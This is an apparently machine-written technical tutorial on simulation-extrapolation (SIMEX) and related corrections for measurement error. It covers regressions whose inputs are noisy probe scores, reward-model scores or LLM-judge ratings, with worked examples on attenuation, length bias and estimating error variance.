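# Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) for correcting probe and reward-model coefficients when the inputs are noisy

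## What noisy inputs do to a regression, and where they arise in probes and reward models

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) is a method for correcting a regression coefficient when one of the inputs is noisy. It adds more noise of known size to that input, tracks how the coefficient changes, and extrapolates the trend back to the point where the input would contain no error. In *Guidance papers on measurement error*, a talk on the STRATOS Initiative's advice to biostatisticians, Keogh lists SIMEX and regression calibration among the simpler corrections for measurement error. Researchers who study language models also face measurement error, because many of the quantities they put into regressions are model outputs. According to *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026), most researchers use such variables "as is", as if they had observed the true values.

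A regression coefficient measures how much an outcome changes with one of its inputs. In the simplest case the model is

Y = α + βX + ε,

where Y is the outcome, X is the input (or regressor), ε is everything else that moves Y, and β is the coefficient, the change in Y per unit of X. Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting the line, estimates β as Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. With several regressors, each coefficient is the change in Y per unit of one regressor while the others stay fixed. This is why regression appeals to people who study how AI systems score text. They can ask whether longer responses earn higher scores among responses of equal quality, without having to write pairs of responses that differ only in length.

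Datasets contain only a stand-in for quality, either a human rating or, increasingly, a number that a model produced. We call the quantity we want the true feature, X, and the stand-in the observed feature, W. The error, U, is W − X.

### Probes, reward models and judges

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form as a weighted sum of the activations at one layer plus a constant. For yes/no properties, a function then converts the result into a probability. High accuracy on labelled examples shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something correlated with the property, such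 as how common a word is when the target was its part of speech.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. As *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains, they usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Under this model, people prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Developers then use the score to pick the best of several candidate responses or as the signal for further training. In the common design that *BiasReducer* (2026) describes, the score is r = w·h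 + b, where h is the model's last hidden representation and w is a vector of weights, so the scoring function is formally a linear probe whose target is human preference.

A judge is a language model that researchers prompt, sometimes very briefly, to rate or classify texts. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), the judge rates from 0 to 10 how much a response agrees with or flatters the user, and returns only the number. If the call to the judge fails or the answer is in the wrong format, the software substitutes a score from a simple heuristic. A column of ratings can therefore mix scores from the judge and the heuristic, and researchers can't tell which are which from the numbers alone.

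The noise that matters to a regression is the gap between a score and the quantity the researcher meant to measure. A probe or reward model with fixed weights will normally return the same score each time it processes the same text, but that score can still be far from the intended quantity.

### Attenuation

Standard SIMEX assumes classical error, the simplest kind, in which W = X + U and U has mean zero and is unrelated to X, the other regressors and ε. These strong conditions roughly hold for a judge whose ratings vary at random, but not for one that overrates long responses.

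Suppose a researcher has W and regresses Y on it as if it were X. Statisticians call the result the naive estimate. In a large sample the slope is

Cov(W, Y)/Var(W) = Cov(X + U, α + βX + ε)/Var(X + U).

In the numerator, U is unrelated to X and to ε, so every term that contains it vanishes. X is unrelated to ε as well, which leaves βσ_X², where σ_X² is the variance of X. In the denominator the error does not vanish, because the variances of unrelated quantities add up to σ_X² + σ_U². Hence

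naive slope = β · σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_U²) = ρβ.

The fraction ρ is the reliability of W, the share of its variance that comes from the true feature. It lies between zero and one, so the naive slope has the right sign but is too close to zero, a bias called attenuation. If β = 1, σ_X² = 1 and the error variance σ_U² is 0.5, the naive slope will be 1/1.5, or 0.667.

In a population where X averages zero, some items with an observed score of 3 have a true value near 3, but many others have a lower true value and a positive error, because low true values are more common than very high ones. If X and U follow normal distributions, the average true value in this group is ρ × 3, which is 2. The group's average outcome is therefore the one expected at X = 2, and a line through groups like this one rises by two thirds of a unit for each unit of W.

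How much this matters depends on the size of the error relative to the spread of the true feature. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, gives benchmarks from astronomy, where noisy spectra cause the same problem. When the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the true feature's, the slope shrinks by about 1%. At a third it shrinks by about 10%, and when the two are equal it shrinks by half. The shrinkage doesn't depend on sample size, so a larger dataset only narrows the confidence interval around ρβ instead of the true slope β.

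A more flexible model does not help either. Ting trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units on data in which Y was exactly twice X, but gave it only a noisy version of X. Its predictions shrank toward the average by the same factor as a straight line's. The factor was about 0.9 when the spread of the true X was three times that of the noise, 0.5 when the two were equal, and 0.1 when the spread of X was only 0.3 times that of the noise. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not change the factor at any strength Ting tried.

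An error that is the same for every input, such as a judge adding one point to every rating, shifts the regression line sideways without changing its slope. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) uses simulated data to contrast this with random error. Units also matter, since scores like these have no natural scale and researchers often divide them by their standard deviation before fitting the regression. Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, point out that noise inflates that standard deviation, so dividing by it undoes part of the shrinkage. If both the true feature and its stand-in have a variance of one, the coefficient is multiplied by the square root of ρ, which in the example above is 0.816, instead of by ρ, which is 0.667. Dividing a standardised coefficient by ρ therefore overcorrects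 it.

### Why noise in the outcome is different

Noise in Y does much less harm. Suppose the researcher knows X exactly but observes Y + e, where e is some error in the outcome. The slope becomes

Cov(X, Y + e)/Var(X) = β + Cov(X, e)/Var(X).

If e is unrelated to X, the last term is zero. The errors in Y average out at each value of X, so the fitted line is still unbiased. The estimate is less precise because the points scatter more around the line, but here a larger sample does help. Errors in W do not average out this way, because they move items sideways into groups where they do not belong.

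That argument depends on the errors being unrelated to the regressor. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which concerns the use of language models in place of survey respondents, gives an example where they are related. The regressor is political affiliation, coded 0 or 1, with half the sample in each group. The language model's answers run too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for the other. The average error is zero, so a check on the overall mean would miss the problem, but the slope is off by exactly δ. The argument is also specific to linear regression with a continuous outcome. With a yes/no outcome, mislabelled cases can bias the coefficients even when the mistakes are random.

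### How the error reaches other regressors

With a single regressor, noise makes the naive slope too small, so an effect found despite the noise is, if anything, understated. Researchers can't rely on this when there is more than one regressor.

Suppose a reward model's score depends on quality and on nothing else that the researcher has measured. Quality, X, has a coefficient of 1, and response length, Z, has a coefficient of 0. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6, since better responses tend to be longer. Length is known exactly from a word count. Quality comes from a judge, with classical error of variance 0.5. Least squares on W and Z solves two equations:

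1.5 b_W + 0.6 b_Z = 1
0.6 b_W + b_Z = 0.6

The left-hand sides contain the variances and covariance of the two regressors, and the right-hand sides contain their covariances with the score. The solution is b_W = 0.64/1.14, about 0.56, and b_Z = 0.30/1.14, about 0.26. A researcher would wrongly report that this reward model favours long responses even after controlling for quality.

The reason is that length carries information about quality. The judge's rating captures quality incompletely, and least squares, which simply finds the best prediction of the score, uses length to recover some of the rest. Jerzak and Jessee give the general formula for the noisy regressor. Its attenuation factor is

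λ = σ²_X|Z/(σ²_X|Z + σ_U²),

where σ²_X|Z is the variance left in X once one knows Z. Here that is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and λ = 0.56. The factor is smaller than ρ whenever the regressors are correlated, because the control removes part of the signal and none of the noise. What the noisy regressor loses leaks into the other coefficient, which moves by β(1 − λ) times the slope of X on Z. In the example this is 0.44 × 0.6, or 0.26.

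The stronger the correlation, the worse both errors become:

| Correlation of quality and length | Naive coefficient on quality (truth: 1) | Naive coefficient on length (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

At a correlation of 0.9, length appears to matter more than twice as much as quality. This bias can also hide a real effect. If the reward model penalised length with a coefficient of −0.26, the naive fit at a correlation of 0.6 would show a length coefficient of about zero. The rule that error biases coefficients toward zero is therefore safe only for a single regressor with classical error.

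A noisy control is still better than none. If the researcher had left quality out, length would have had a coefficient of 0.6, and controlling for the judge's ratings removes 56% of that. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same behaviour in simulations with neural networks, where the control variable ranged from noise-free to pure noise. A partly noisy control removed part of the bias, and the remaining bias stayed flat as the sample grew.

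Larger samples make the spurious length coefficient look more significant. If ε in the example also has a variance of 1, the coefficient is about 2 standard errors from zero with 100 responses, 6 with 1,000 and 20 with 10,000. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied this problem in psychology, where researchers often claim that a new measure predicts an outcome over and above an old one. They found that the false positive rate was highest with large samples and moderate reliability, and in some cases approached 100%. Studies of reward models can easily include tens of thousands of responses, so they normally face this risk.

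Length is also a realistic example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, so part of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) illustrate the practical difficulty in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They regressed people's ratings of 29,347 chatbot responses on twelve features of the text, including proxies for the qualities people say they want. Length had the largest coefficient, 5.56 points on a 100-point scale per standard deviation. Several of the proxies were poor. For example, the density of numbers and names was meant to capture factuality, but with the other features in the model it had almost no association with how factual readers thought a response was, while length did have an association.

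One would expect this pattern if length were standing in for quality that the proxies had missed, but also if readers simply like long answers. The regression cannot separate these two explanations. A correction that assumes classical error would not settle which is right, because classical error is a poor description of a proxy that barely tracks its target.

An experiment can sometimes avoid the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on mathematics questions, where answers can be shortened or padded and stay correct. Correctness is held constant, so researchers don't need a noisy measure of it to isolate the effect of length. On this test, a reward model based on the language model DeBERTa favoured verbose answers, while some state-of-the-art ones penalised them. Most attributes are harder to hold constant than mathematical correctness, so researchers control for them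 statistically.

### Three settings

In work on language models, noisy inputs enter regressions in three main ways, which go here by the letters (a), (b) and (c).

In setting (a), the regressor is a probe score or a reward score, and the outcome is some behaviour. For example, a researcher might ask how much more often a model refuses requests when a probe indicates that it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses probes on the activations just before a model starts its reasoning to predict whether the model will emit a particular marker. The best probe reached a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. (AUC is the probability that a random case with the marker gets a higher score than a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance.) An AUC like this could mean that the property is only weakly related to the behaviour, or that the relationship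 is strong but the probe measures the property poorly. A naive coefficient has the same ambiguity, since a β of 1 with a reliability of 0.3 gives the same slope as a β of 0.3 with no error. Only outside information about the size of the error can distinguish the two cases. The classical model, in which scores scatter around the true value, can also be wrong here. A probe's output is itself a prediction, so the true value may instead scatter around the score (Berkson error).

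In setting (b), the regressors are attributes that a judge has rated, and the outcome is a reward score or another measure of response quality. For example, *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) relates people's scores for AI responses to attributes such as reasoning and nuance. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) studied which features of an interviewee's answer make it useful to a study. They had a language model rate 16,940 answers on seven characteristics, computed three others directly from the text, and regressed a rating of the answer's contribution to the findings on all ten. Relevance to the research question had by far the largest standardised coefficient, at 0.536, compared with 0.001 for clarity.

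The judge's agreement with human raters varied across the seven attributes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it ranged from 0.87 for whether an answer conveys personal meaning to 0.61 for clarity, with relevance to the research question at 0.69. Agreement is not the same as reliability, but differences this large suggest that the coefficients in the ranking have shrunk by different amounts. Relevance probably does belong at the top, since its rating was among the noisier ones and its coefficient was still several times larger than any other. The order of the small coefficients is less certain. Response length is measured exactly, so its coefficient of 0.048 may include part of the effect of noisier attributes correlated with it. Attenuation alone cannot reduce a sizeable effect to the 0.001 found for clarity, but attenuation combined with a bias in the opposite direction from a correlated attribute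 could.

The error in judge-rated attributes also may not be classical. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, the judges' sycophancy ratings correlated with response length at 0.18 overall and at 0.55 among responses to users who appealed to authority. Some of this correlation may be real, since flattery adds words. Or the judges may have been reacting to length, in which case U is related to another regressor and the formulas above no longer hold. However, the correlation was −0.16 for prompts that invited praise of the user, because the most sycophantic responses there were short and effusive. This is evidence that the judges were not reacting to length alone.

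In setting (c), the problem arises one step earlier, when the probe is trained. The activations are the regressors, the property is the outcome, and the coefficients are the probe's weights. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits such probes to activations from before a model has written anything, to predict how often it will succeed at a task. It uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, for success rates and logistic regression for yes/no targets. The activations have no recording error, but they also vary for reasons unrelated to the property. With thousands of correlated activations, error in any one of them can bias the coefficients of the others, so error can change the direction that the probe reads as well as shrink its weights.

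Spelling mistakes are a well-documented source of such variation. *Latent Undertow* (2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical noise, and shows that a typo sharply rotates the activations at the affected token. A probe that reads that position can fail even when the model's reply remains fluent. The error is not classical if people who type carelessly also differ in the property the probe is meant to detect, because it is then related to the true feature. The disturbance fades within a handful of tokens, so a probe that reads the activations slightly later avoids much of it without statistical correction.

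## Choosing the coefficient to estimate and measuring the noise

SIMEX takes the error variance, σ_U², as an input, and a researcher who supplies the wrong value gets a wrong coefficient without any warning. Before measuring the variance, the researcher has to decide which coefficient to estimate, because for some purposes the naive coefficient is the right one.

### When to leave the coefficient alone

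Suppose a company regresses a measure of harm, Y, on a noisy probe score, W, to build a monitor that flags conversations for human review. The scores the monitor receives in use will be as noisy as those in the training data, so the company should use the naive slope ρβ, which gives the best prediction of Y from W in a linear regression. In the earlier example, where β = 1, σ_X² = 1 and σ_U² = 0.5, predictions with the naive slope of 0.667 have a mean squared error of 0.33 plus the variance of ε. Correcting the slope to its true value of 1 raises the 0.33 to 0.50, because the predictions then carry the full error in W.

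A claim about the underlying concept, by contrast, needs the corrected coefficient. For example, the claim that a model refuses more often when it recognises a test is about X. The naive coefficient of 0.667 would rise to 0.9 with a probe whose reliability was 0.9, even though the model had not changed. Comparisons between attributes that a judge rates with unequal noise, such as Ivey and colleagues' ranking of what makes an interview answer useful, also need corrected coefficients.

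The case for leaving a monitor uncorrected also depends on its inputs staying equally noisy. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated changes in that noise. They fitted a logistic regression with a single input to 2,000 cases, applied it to 2,000 new ones, and regressed the new outcomes on the predicted log-odds. The slope of this second regression should be 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The median slope was 1.00 when the input was equally noisy in both samples, 0.38 when it was noisier in the new sample, and 3.11 when it was less noisy there.

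A company could cause the last of these problems by improving its monitor. Suppose it fits the regression with one judge rating per conversation, then averages four ratings in use. If the errors are independent, the error variance falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and the reliability rises from 0.667 to 0.889, which is now the best slope for the monitor. The naive slope is too small and the fully corrected slope is too large. The best slope can also change because the conversations do. If the true feature varies less in use, with σ_X² at 0.25, the best slope drops to 0.333 even if the judge's error variance stays at 0.5. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which a medical study can only afford a noisy measurement but doctors later make decisions with the true one, so the corrected coefficient is the right one for prediction too.

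Statisticians don't fully agree on whether to correct for measurement error when predicting from many inputs. *MEBoost* (2017), which introduces a method for selecting variables measured with error, cites Buonaccorsi's argument that correction is pointless if future inputs will also be noisy. It agrees that this holds for simple linear regression in large samples, but in its simulations correction reduced prediction error whether the new inputs were noisy or not. The simulations involved choosing among variables, which may explain the difference. A team that builds a monitor from thousands of activations can decide by comparing the corrected and uncorrected versions on held-out data, as long as that data is as noisy as the real inputs will be. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) warns that papers on measurement error sometimes test predictions on error-free inputs, which is a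 different task.

### Error relative to a target

Because probes and reward models are normally deterministic, their scores have no error until the researcher names the quantity they should have matched. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, offer a way to do this. They write each measurement as a target value plus noise,

measurement of unit i under replicate s = target value of unit i + noise,

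where a unit is the thing being scored and a replicate is one instance of whatever varies between repeat measurements, such as a random seed. The target value is the average over all the replicates that could have occurred. In their tests of language models, rerunning a prompt gives identical answers, so they use prompts as the replicates, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options.

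A researcher might treat a column of judge ratings as noisy measurements of the average rating this judge would give over many runs with this prompt, its average over all reasonable prompts, or the rating a careful human would give. Moving from the first target to the last normally counts more as error, which increases both σ_U² and the correction. None of the corrected coefficients is wrong, but they are coefficients on different quantities, so a paper that reports one should state which target it uses.

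The difference can be large. Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, had a judge model called Jev rate 16 summaries of a news article in a single call. They measured how much each rating changed when an added instruction told the judge to give more or less weight to length or formality. These changes correlated at 0.68 between two runs with the summaries in the same order, but at only 0.32 between runs with different orders. If we read these correlations as reliabilities, error makes up 32% of the variance when the researcher repeats the same call, and 68% when the order varies too. Changes in ratings are usually noisier than the ratings themselves, so error would probably make up a smaller share of the variance in ordinary ratings. But estimating σ_U² by rerunning identical calls would still miss the order effect.

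Some things that change a score should not be averaged away as noise. Li and Ni call a setting a replicate if it isn't named in the reported result and any value could stand in for any other. If the setting is named, as in "two-shot accuracy", they call it a protocol and analyse each value separately. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt. With two solved examples, Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a lead of 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and pooling the settings produced a single winner in 15 of them.

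The same rule applies to regressors. Differences between rubrics are error if a claim is about sycophancy in general, but not if it is about sycophancy as a particular rubric defines it, because then the rubric is part of the target. Li and Ni decide this before they analyse the data. When in doubt, they treat a setting as a protocol, because the only harm in separating two settings that agree is lost statistical power. Deciding early is especially important for a correction, because a researcher who decides afterwards can pick the target that gives the largest coefficient.

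### Estimating the error variance from replicates

Suppose a judge has rated each of N responses K times, and call the ratings of response i W_i1 to W_iK, with average W̄_i. The error variance of a single rating is the average of the variances within each response:

σ̂_U² = (1/N) Σ_i s_i², where s_i² = Σ_k (W_ik − W̄_i)²/(K − 1).

With two ratings per response, s_i² is half the squared difference between them. If five responses receive the pairs (7, 8), (4, 4), (6, 3), (9, 8) and (2, 4), the within-response variances are 0.5, 0, 4.5, 0.5 and 2, and their mean, σ̂_U², is 1.5. *Statistics Notes* recommends averaging the variances rather than the standard deviations. Averaging the standard deviations and squaring the result would give 0.98, about a third too low.

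To turn this into a reliability, we also need the spread between responses. Li and Ni use the intraclass correlation, which compares the mean square between units (MSB, which is K times the variance of the unit averages) with the mean square within units (MSW, which is σ̂_U²):

ρ̂ for one rating = (MSB − MSW)/(MSB + (K − 1)MSW)
ρ̂ for the average of K ratings = 1 − MSW/MSB

In the example, MSB is 11.25, so the reliability is 0.76 for one rating and 0.87 for the average of two. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of K ratings as Kρ₁/(1 + (K − 1)ρ₁), where ρ₁ is the reliability of one rating. Yamamoto and Kuroki's data fit the formula well. The correlation between single orders was 0.32, from which the formula predicts 0.79 for averages of eight orders, and they observed 0.78.

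The error variance entered into SIMEX has to be that of the regressor, which is σ̂_U²/K if the regression uses the average of K ratings. Suppose a researcher averages four ratings, each with error variance σ_U² = 0.5, and σ_X² = 1. If the researcher enters 0.5 instead of 0.125, an exact correction would return 1.6 for a true coefficient of 1.

Another mistake is to count harmless differences as noise. Say two prompts give the same ratings apart from random error, except that the second prompt adds one point to everything. The shift adds 0.5 to the within-response variance, which would double a σ_U² of 0.5. If the regression uses ratings from only one of the prompts, the shift has no effect on the slope, and the correction would be much too large. Subtracting each prompt's average rating before computing the variances removes the problem. (With only a few responses, the divisor also needs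 a small adjustment.)

Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, describe a shortcut for estimating reliability from pairs of ratings. Regressing the second rating on the first gives a slope of Cov(W₁, W₂)/Var(W₁), which equals the reliability, σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_U²), if the errors are independent. If the regression of interest also includes response length, adding length to the regression between ratings makes the slope on the first rating equal λ, the smaller attenuation factor that applies when the regressors are correlated.

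If the errors are normal, rating 200 responses twice gives an estimate of the noise variance, σ̂_U², with a relative standard error of about 10%. With 50 responses, it is about 20%. For N responses rated K times each, the formula is approximately √(2/(N(K − 1))). The responses should be a random sample from the main dataset, since a judge may be more consistent on easy cases.

The formula also assumes that the ratings are interchangeable, but some would be noisier than others if each came from a different prompt. Spicker, Wallace and Yi (2021) show in *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* that standard SIMEX still works if every item has all the ratings and the regressor is their average, because it needs only the average of the error variances. If different items are missing different ratings, which can easily happen when judge calls fail, the items no longer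 share a single error variance, and the researcher has to estimate one for each prompt.

Error variance may also depend on the true value. A judge's ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 have little room to vary when a response deserves a 10. Keogh and White suggest plotting the standard deviation of each item's ratings against their mean. If there is a trend, a transformation such as the logarithm may remove it.

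Replicates only measure error that varies between them. Keogh and White consider a more general model, W = ψ + θX + error, where ψ is a constant shift, θ stretches or compresses the scale, and the errors of two replicates may be correlated. Replicates of W contain no information about ψ, θ or the correlation. They therefore can't separate an error they all share, such as a judge's bias toward long responses, from the true feature, and the estimate of σ_U² is too low.

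*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, shows that judges can be consistent and still biased. Between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated ratings came from the researchers' choice to sample at temperature 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). At temperature 0, the cheaper judges had reliabilities of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single rating, but changing the temperature hardly affected how severe or lenient each judge was. Someone who took replicates at temperature 0 would conclude that there was almost nothing to correct, even though the judges were "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction".

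### When most of the error comes from the prompt

Collecting more data, the usual response to noise, helps only if the new data varies whatever is causing the noise. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives an example from research on evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell that someone is testing it. A common probe for this is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Researchers then score each model by how well this direction separates new examples of the two kinds, and ask whether larger models score higher.

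Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 prompt pairs with identical task text. The models were four versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models tended to score higher with 21 of the pairs and lower with the other 15. The correlation between score and log model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, which includes the results of two published studies that disagreed about its sign.

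Only 0.8% of the variance in the score came from stable differences between models. Noël calculates the reliability of a comparison between models as

σ_m²/(σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(kn)),

where k is the number of prompt pairs, n is the number of blocks of test items and σ_m² is the variance between models. The term σ_mw² is the variance that arises because different prompt pairs favour different models, σ_mi² is the same for items, and σ_res² is the remainder. With one prompt pair and one block of items, the reliability is 0.018. More items reduce only the terms divided by n, and σ_mw² is 13.4 times as large as σ_mi², so even an unlimited number of items would raise the reliability to just 0.021. With unlimited prompt pairs and the study's own set of items, it would reach 0.541.

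If someone used this score as a regressor, for example to test whether models that are more aware of tests refuse more often, its reliability of 0.018 would shrink the naive slope to about 2% of the true one, and a correction would have to multiply it by 56. Such a correction would be unreliable, particularly when the variance estimates come from four models. Averaging over prompts is the better option. Noël estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take about nine prompt pairs if models differ as much as the published scores suggest, but with the differences Noël measured, no number of pairs would be enough.

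The exact figures are specific to this set of models. When Noël repeated the study on two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the model's share of the variance was again small and prompts again mattered more than items, but reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. The figures also describe comparisons between models. In a regression across texts, a single probe scores every text, so the choice of prompt matters if probes built from different prompts would rank the texts differently. There is reason to expect that they would, because two directions from the same prompt pair but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. A researcher can measure the effect by building several probes from different prompts, putting their scores on a common scale, and treating the scores as replicates.

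Other studies disagree about how much prompts matter, so prompt noise has to be measured for each task. Li and Ni found that a single prompt measures the difficulty of a test question with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model they tried. But in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the choice between a basic prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with added reference material accounted for little of the variance in language models' ratings.

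Even a score averaged over many prompts may measure the wrong thing. In Noël's data, a simple classifier that used only which words appeared could distinguish the two kinds of test item with an AUC of 0.993. A probe could score well by detecting the format of a multiple-choice question. Replicates can't reveal this error because it would be consistent across them, so the researcher needs an independent measure of the true feature.

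### Estimating it from a validation sample

A validation sample is a subset of items for which the researcher also knows the true feature X, or has a human label to treat as true. The researcher can then calculate each item's error, W − X, and σ̂_U² is the variance of these errors over the subset. It includes error from every source, whether sampling, the prompt or a misunderstanding that all the replicates share. Keogh and White regard a validation sample as the ideal source of information for this reason.

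With a validation sample, the researcher can also check whether the error is classical, in which case a regression of W on X has a slope of 1. If a judge avoids the ends of the scale and the slope is 0.5, then W − X is related to X, and the variance of W − X is the wrong number to give SIMEX. When the relationship is a straight line, the researcher can subtract the intercept from W, divide by the slope, and use the variance of the new errors. This step is essential for reward scores, which have no natural unit and can't be subtracted from a human rating until both are on the same scale. If the validation sample shows that the errors are also related to response length or to the outcome, no choice of σ_U² can fix the problem.

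The main weakness of using human labels as the reference is that they also contain errors. If the judge's error variance is 0.5 and the label's is 0.25, and the errors are unrelated, the variance of the difference is 0.75. The researcher would then attribute the humans' errors to the judge and overcorrect. The check on the slope also fails, because noise in the label attenuates the regression of W on the label. With σ_X² = 1, the slope would be 0.8, as if the judge were compressing the scale. If the humans' errors are random, a second, independent label on part of the sample solves both problems, because the researcher can use it to estimate the label's error variance and subtract it. A second label doesn't help if the humans share a bias. The *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers studies of diet, recommends that corrections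 based on an imperfect reference always include a sensitivity analysis.

### Using a reported reliability

Often the only information is a reliability that someone else has published. If ρ is the reliability of the score and Var(W) is its variance in the same data, then

σ̂_U² = (1 − ρ)Var(W).

The square root of the noise variance σ_U² is the standard error of measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, uses it to put error bars on benchmark scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement is 1.58 points and σ_U² is 2.5.

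The reliability and Var(W) should come from the same data, because reliability depends on how much the true feature varies. Suppose a paper reports a reliability of 0.667 for a judge with σ_U² = 0.5, on responses from many different models, where σ_X² = 1. Another researcher uses the judge on responses from a single strong model, where σ_X² is 0.25 and Var(W) is 0.75. Applying the published reliability to the new variance gives a σ̂_U² of 0.25, half the true value, so even an exact correction returns 0.5 when β is 1. It would be better to calculate σ_U² from the variance in the original paper, which gives 0.5, and use that value for the new responses. This assumes that the judge's errors are equally large on the new responses, which is more plausible than assuming that the reliability is the same.

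Readers may also have to work out which quantity a published reliability estimate describes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a value of 0.7 as 70% true differences in quality and 30% measurement error. But it estimates reliability without a human reference, so "true quality" here can only mean whatever the judge consistently responds to. The measure also applies to estimates from a statistical model of the ratings, so it may not be the reliability of the raw ratings that a researcher puts into a regression.

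Many papers report agreement coefficients such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which compare the agreement between raters with the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if ratings were paired at random. If D_o and D_e are mean squared differences, and the raters have independent errors, equal error variances and the same average, then D_o is 2σ_U² and D_e is 2(σ_X² + σ_U²), so alpha equals ρ, apart from small-sample adjustments.

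Each of these conditions can fail. Alpha has several versions, and the one for unordered categories treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5, so it can be far below the reliability of the numerical rating. A rater who consistently scores one point higher lowers alpha but does not change a slope if that rater scored every item. When alpha compares a judge with a human, it reflects the errors of both. With σ_X² = 1, a judge's error variance of 0.2 and a human's of 0.8, alpha is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, while the judge's own reliability is 0.83. A researcher who used alpha as ρ would overestimate the judge's error variance by a factor of two. Shared errors can make the researcher underestimate it instead, since two judges that both favour long responses will agree more than their accuracy justifies. If the ratings are public, it is usually easier to compute σ_U² from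 them directly.

### What a wrong error variance costs

With a single regressor and classical error, the exact correction is

corrected slope = naive slope × Var(W)/(Var(W) − assumed σ_U²).

SIMEX approximates this by extrapolation. The table uses the earlier example, with a true σ_U² of 0.5, a Var(W) of 1.5 and a true coefficient of 1. The last two columns add response length, which correlates with quality at 0.6 but has no effect of its own.

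| Assumed σ_U², as a multiple of the true value | Quality, only regressor (truth: 1) | Quality, with length included (truth: 1) | Length (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.64 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.57 | −2.14 |
| 3 | diverges | −1.78 | 1.67 |

Overestimating the noise is much more dangerous than underestimating it. Assuming half the true error variance still removes part of the bias, but assuming twice the true error variance produces a coefficient twice its true value. At three times, the assumed error accounts for all the variance of W, and the formula divides by zero. Including length makes the correction more sensitive to errors in the noise estimate, because it leaves less signal relative to the noise. An error variance that is 50% too high would then lead a researcher to report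 that this reward model penalises long responses, when length has no effect on its scores.

In a simulation, Villarini, Treppiedi and Noto, in *Sensitivity of the SIMulation-EXtrapolation (SIMEX) Methodology to Mis-specification of the Statistical Properties*, found SIMEX fairly robust. As the true standard deviation of the measurement error rose to twice the value given to SIMEX, the error in the SIMEX slope grew from 5% to 30%, while the error in the ordinary least squares slope grew from 20% to 50%. The shape of the error distribution made little difference to the slope, and its mean made none. However, they only tested underestimates of the noise, which is the safer direction, so their results don't apply to someone who overestimates it by taking σ_U² from a noisy human label.

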